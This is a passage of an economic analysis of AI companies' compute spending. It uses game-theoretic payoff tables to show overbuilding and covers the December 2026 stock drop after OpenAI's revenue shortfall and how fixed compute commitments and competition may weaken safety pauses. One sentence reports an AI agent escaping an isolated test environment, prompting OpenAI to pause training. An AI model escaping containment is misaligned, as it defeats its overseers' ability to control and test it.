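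Pichai had a good argument for his own company. Google could use spare data centres for its other services, and it had an enormous search business to protect. But Alphabet was then investing about $13 billion a quarter, or $52 billion a year. Bernstein and Cummings expect six companies to spend $5.7 trillion between 2026 and 2030, which averages about $190 billion a year for each. Pichai's argument does not automatically justify spending that much. Even if spending too little is three times as costly as spending too much, under the newsvendor rule a company should buy only enough to meet the 75th percentile of forecast demand.

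These executives also had personal reasons to prefer the risk of spending too much. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so other shareholders can't remove him if the spending fails. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, explain that managers may copy each other because a shared failure does less harm to their job prospects. Executives without Zuckerberg's protection therefore have a reason to overbuild alongside their competitors, since they can blame the market if everyone fails but will look incompetent if they alone miss the boom.

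In December 2025, Dario Amodei suggested that some AI companies were committing too much money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). Anthropic has since committed hundreds of billions of dollars itself.

### A two-firm game

A simple game shows how two sensible companies can build too much. Each must choose a small or a large data centre before it knows what demand will be. The payoffs are invented numbers, which could be read as billions of dollars.

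| What the companies build | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both small | 4 each | 2 each |
| Both large | 6 each | −6 each |
| One large, one small | 9 for the large builder, 1 for the small | −4 for the large builder, 2 for the small |

If both companies put the chance of high demand at 70%, each can expect the following average payoffs:

| | Rival builds small | Rival builds large |
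|---|---|---|
| Build small | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Build large | 5.1 | 2.4 |

Each company expects to earn more by building large, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build large and expect 2.4 each, although they would have expected 3.4 each if both had built small. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The outcome depends on *p*, the chance of high demand. Against a small rival, building large is better when *p* is above about 55% (13*p* − 4 > 2 + 2*p*). Against a large rival, it is better when *p* is above about 62% (12*p* − 6 > 2 − *p*). Both companies prefer two small data centres to two large ones when *p* is below 80% (2 + 2*p* > 12*p* − 6).

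| Chance of high demand | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 55% | Both build small |
| 55% to 62% | One builds large and the other small |
| 62% to 80% | Both build large, but both would do better small |
| Above 80% | Both build large and are right to |

When the chance of high demand is between 55% and 62%, a company does best to build small if its rival builds large. At 58%, for example, a company that visibly commits to a large data centre has an expected payoff of 3.5, and its rival does best to build small and accept 1.4. Each company therefore wants to sign its contract first, which is Dixit's point about commitment. Above 62%, committing first no longer deters the rival from building large.

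An optimistic forecast does much more damage when both companies believe it. Suppose the true chance of high demand is 50%, but anyone who relies on a popular forecast thinks it is 70%.

| Who relies on the forecast | Optimist expects, at the true odds | Realist expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company | | 3 | 6 |
| One company | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Both companies | 0 | | 0 |

If only one company is too optimistic about demand, it loses 0.5 and its realistic rival loses 1.5. If both are too optimistic, each loses 3. Companies are more likely to make this mistake together when they rely on the same forecast. If each independently misjudged demand 30% of the time, both would do so only 9% of the time, and their combined loss would average 1.4. If they shared a forecast, both would misjudge demand 30% of the time, and their combined loss would average 1.8. The claim that internet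 traffic doubled every 100 days was one such shared forecast. AI investors may have one too. Luke Lango, a technology analyst quoted in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*, described exponential demand as the "core assumption underlying the AI bull thesis".

The game leaves out a great deal. Real companies can build in stages, rent out spare capacity, use it for research, or change course after seeing what a rival does. More than two are competing, and none knows the others' forecasts. The game also leaves out customers, who benefit from the lower prices when both companies build large. Building "too much" here means building too much for the companies' profits. They could avoid this by agreeing to build less, but competitors who agree to restrict capacity to protect their profits normally break antitrust law.

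### Revenue, compute and limited liability

The race can also speed itself up. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more compute, and the compute makes the next models better. Companies can't wait for each step to finish, so they order compute based on revenue they expect but haven't yet earned.

Investors make the loop faster. OpenAI is trying to sell shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026). That is about 25 times its annualized revenue. At that valuation, OpenAI could raise $20 billion, or 40% of a year's revenue, by selling 1.6% of the company. If disappointing sales halved the valuation, it would have to sell twice as much of the company to raise the same amount.

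Anthropic hopes to strengthen the loop by having AI do more of its research. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, "closing the loop" is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. But more compute does not guarantee better sales. OpenAI had signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of compute when customers responded poorly to GPT-6.2.

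Limited liability gives shareholders another reason to accept risk. They can't lose more than they invested, so when a company has large debts, its lenders bear much of the loss from a very bad outcome. The table shows a company that owes $100 billion and can choose among three plans, each with two equally likely results.

| Value of the company | Average | Shareholders get on average | Lenders get on average |
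|---|---|---|---|
| $90bn or $130bn | $110bn | $15bn | $95bn |
| $20bn or $200bn | $110bn | $50bn | $60bn |
| $0 or $180bn | $90bn | $40bn | $50bn |

The second plan has the same average as the first, but its wider range moves $35 billion from lenders to shareholders. Shareholders even prefer the third plan to the first, although it destroys $20 billion of value.

Lenders know this, which is one reason they asked Broadcom and Google for guarantees before financing Anthropic's compute. Suppliers with long contracts are in a similar position to lenders. The incentive is strongest for a company close to bankruptcy, but OpenAI and Anthropic both have shareholders with a great deal to lose. Anthropic says its policy is to be able to pay for its compute even in a 10th percentile year, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the table.

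### The stock market after OpenAI's shortfall

On the evening of December 3, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's run rate had stalled at about $50 billion. Technology shares fell sharply the next day.

| | Change on December 4 |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave, which rents compute to OpenAI | −12.2% |
| Nebius, a competitor of CoreWeave | −11.5% |
| Oracle, OpenAI's largest supplier | −9.5% |
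| Nvidia | −7.8% |
| Nasdaq Composite index | −2.4% |
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% |
| Anthropic | +4.1% |

Deutscher blames the fall on both OpenAI and a report that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. That report came weeks after news that regulators were examining Nvidia's accounting. On the morning of the fall, the government also announced that the country had lost 6,000 jobs in November, although economists had expected a gain of about 85,000. But the jobs figures probably explain little of the fall, because most shares outside technology held up better, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

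Shares in CoreWeave and Oracle fell further than Nvidia's, even though Nvidia had bad news of its own, so investors were evidently worried about OpenAI's ability to pay its suppliers. Nebius fell almost as much as CoreWeave, which suggests a broader worry about demand for rented compute. But Anthropic's shares rose, which fits Lango's view, reported by Kiplinger, that demand was probably shifting between AI companies rather than collapsing. A single day's prices aren't enough evidence to be sure.

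Share prices are also a crude measure of forecasting error. AI shares fell in October too, as Wheatley reported, although that month's revision of OpenAI's run rate was only an accounting change. The December shortfall was real, but Xinhua and Deutscher describe the missed figure as a target. If OpenAI set it to motivate staff, the company may privately have expected less, in which case its forecasting error was smaller than 20%.

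### Slower building, mergers or cheaper compute

A missed forecast should eventually slow construction, because investors become less willing to pay for it. OpenAI had already cut the goal for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion before the *Journal*'s report. But tighter funding affects new orders first, because companies have already signed contracts for data centres that will open in 2027 and 2028. Oracle says it has the money to finish the capacity that OpenAI ordered. Even a sudden loss of confidence might therefore take a year or two to reduce the amount of new compute.

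Companies might also merge, but only a few would be left to do so. You and Bye found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only dedicated AI developers with a run rate of at least $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. xAI, one of the smaller developers, has already become part of SpaceX, though Elon Musk controlled both. Grenadier's model suggests that companies would build more cautiously if they had fewer competitors. Losing a few small developers would not be enough to have that effect, because Google and the other large technology companies would still be in the race.

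The first effect is likely to be cheaper compute. If OpenAI took less capacity than its suppliers expected, they would have to find other customers, and prices would fall. Anthropic would benefit immediately, since it spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term compute in the third quarter. Prices a third lower would have saved it about $1.7 billion and given it an operating profit instead of a loss. OpenAI would still owe the old prices on its fixed contracts, which would put it in a similar position to the telecoms companies that had to compete with bankrupt rivals' fibre.

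One company's missed forecast can help its competitors build faster. The race would slow only if most companies missed their forecasts at the same time, which is more likely if they all relied on the same assumption about demand.

### Do commitments weaken safety restraint?

Some people fear, plausibly, that companies with huge compute bills will release models before testing them properly. Suppose Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons and lost 10% of a quarter's revenue, which is about $2 billion at October's run rate. If it could cut its compute spending in proportion, it would save around $1.2 billion, and the delay would cost only about $0.8 billion. If its compute payments were fixed, the delay would cost the full $2 billion, about two and a half times as much.

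Commitments to suppliers can also make an accident more expensive, because a company that had to withdraw a dangerous model would still owe the money. A model's availability can be interrupted, as in June 2026, when an American export order suspended new Claude models. However, managers under financial pressure may give more weight to the cost of a delay, which is certain and immediate, than to an accident that may never happen.

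There is direct evidence that competition weakens safety policies. Anthropic once had a firm commitment to pause if its models became too dangerous. In February 2026 it replaced this with a rule that it would pause only if there were a material risk of catastrophe and it held a leading position in the industry, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would only change who led the race. The two-firm game supports him on the incentive, since at 70% a company that stays small while its rival builds large gets 1.3 instead of 2.4. OpenAI may similarly adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*.

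Competition was evidently enough to weaken both policies while the companies' commitments were much smaller, so neither change shows that compute payments were the reason. OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025, before it signed its $300 billion contract with Oracle. Anthropic revised its policy before it rented compute from SpaceX or sold shares to the public.

The link between commitments and safety therefore remains an inference, though a reasonable one. OpenAI argued in an older post on cooperation that companies are more likely to keep to safety standards if they have less to lose when a competitor breaks them. Large fixed payments increase what a company has to lose. Investors may add to the pressure. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its best models. This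 shows that analysts see safeguards as a possible cost, but not that shareholders have demanded weaker ones.

Companies do sometimes accept such costs. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from an isolated test environment. At the time, it had contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI's revenue stalled soon afterwards, but the *Journal*'s sources blamed GPT-6.2, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell what the pause cost.

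Amodei likewise says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or much of its lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company has sometimes done this but says that at other times it has not. Internal records of why a company delayed a model or refused to delay it would be better evidence, especially records from months when a large payment was due.

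### Proposals to slow down together

Both companies now say they want the industry to slow down when necessary, but neither wants to slow down alone. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warning that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes.

Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In Mowshowitz's interpretation, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will slow its research only if the whole industry does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes these evaluators, who would have much the same access as the company's own risk assessors,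 check its safety practices and report incidents.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable their models could become relative to people. They could pass a limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits would rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better.

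Four days later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected to basing a limit on perplexity, which measures a model after its first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

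Enforcement is a bigger problem than measurement. Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In the two-firm game at 70%, an agreement to build small raises each company's expected payoff from 2.4 to 3.4, but a company that secretly breaks it gets 5.1. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the penalty needed to deter cheating would have to exceed 3.4, the company's entire expected payoff from complying. Outside evaluators would make cheating easier to detect, so Anthropic's plan to admit them could help OpenAI's proposal work.

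Existing compute commitments would make any agreement to limit capability harder to reach. Under a limit, companies could still sell the models they already had and use chips reserved for training to serve customers. But Anthropic's payments for compute rise steeply from late 2027. If its 2028 revenue forecast depends on models that a limit would delay, the company would have to renegotiate its contracts or ask investors for more money. OpenAI would face the same difficulty with its 2030 forecast.
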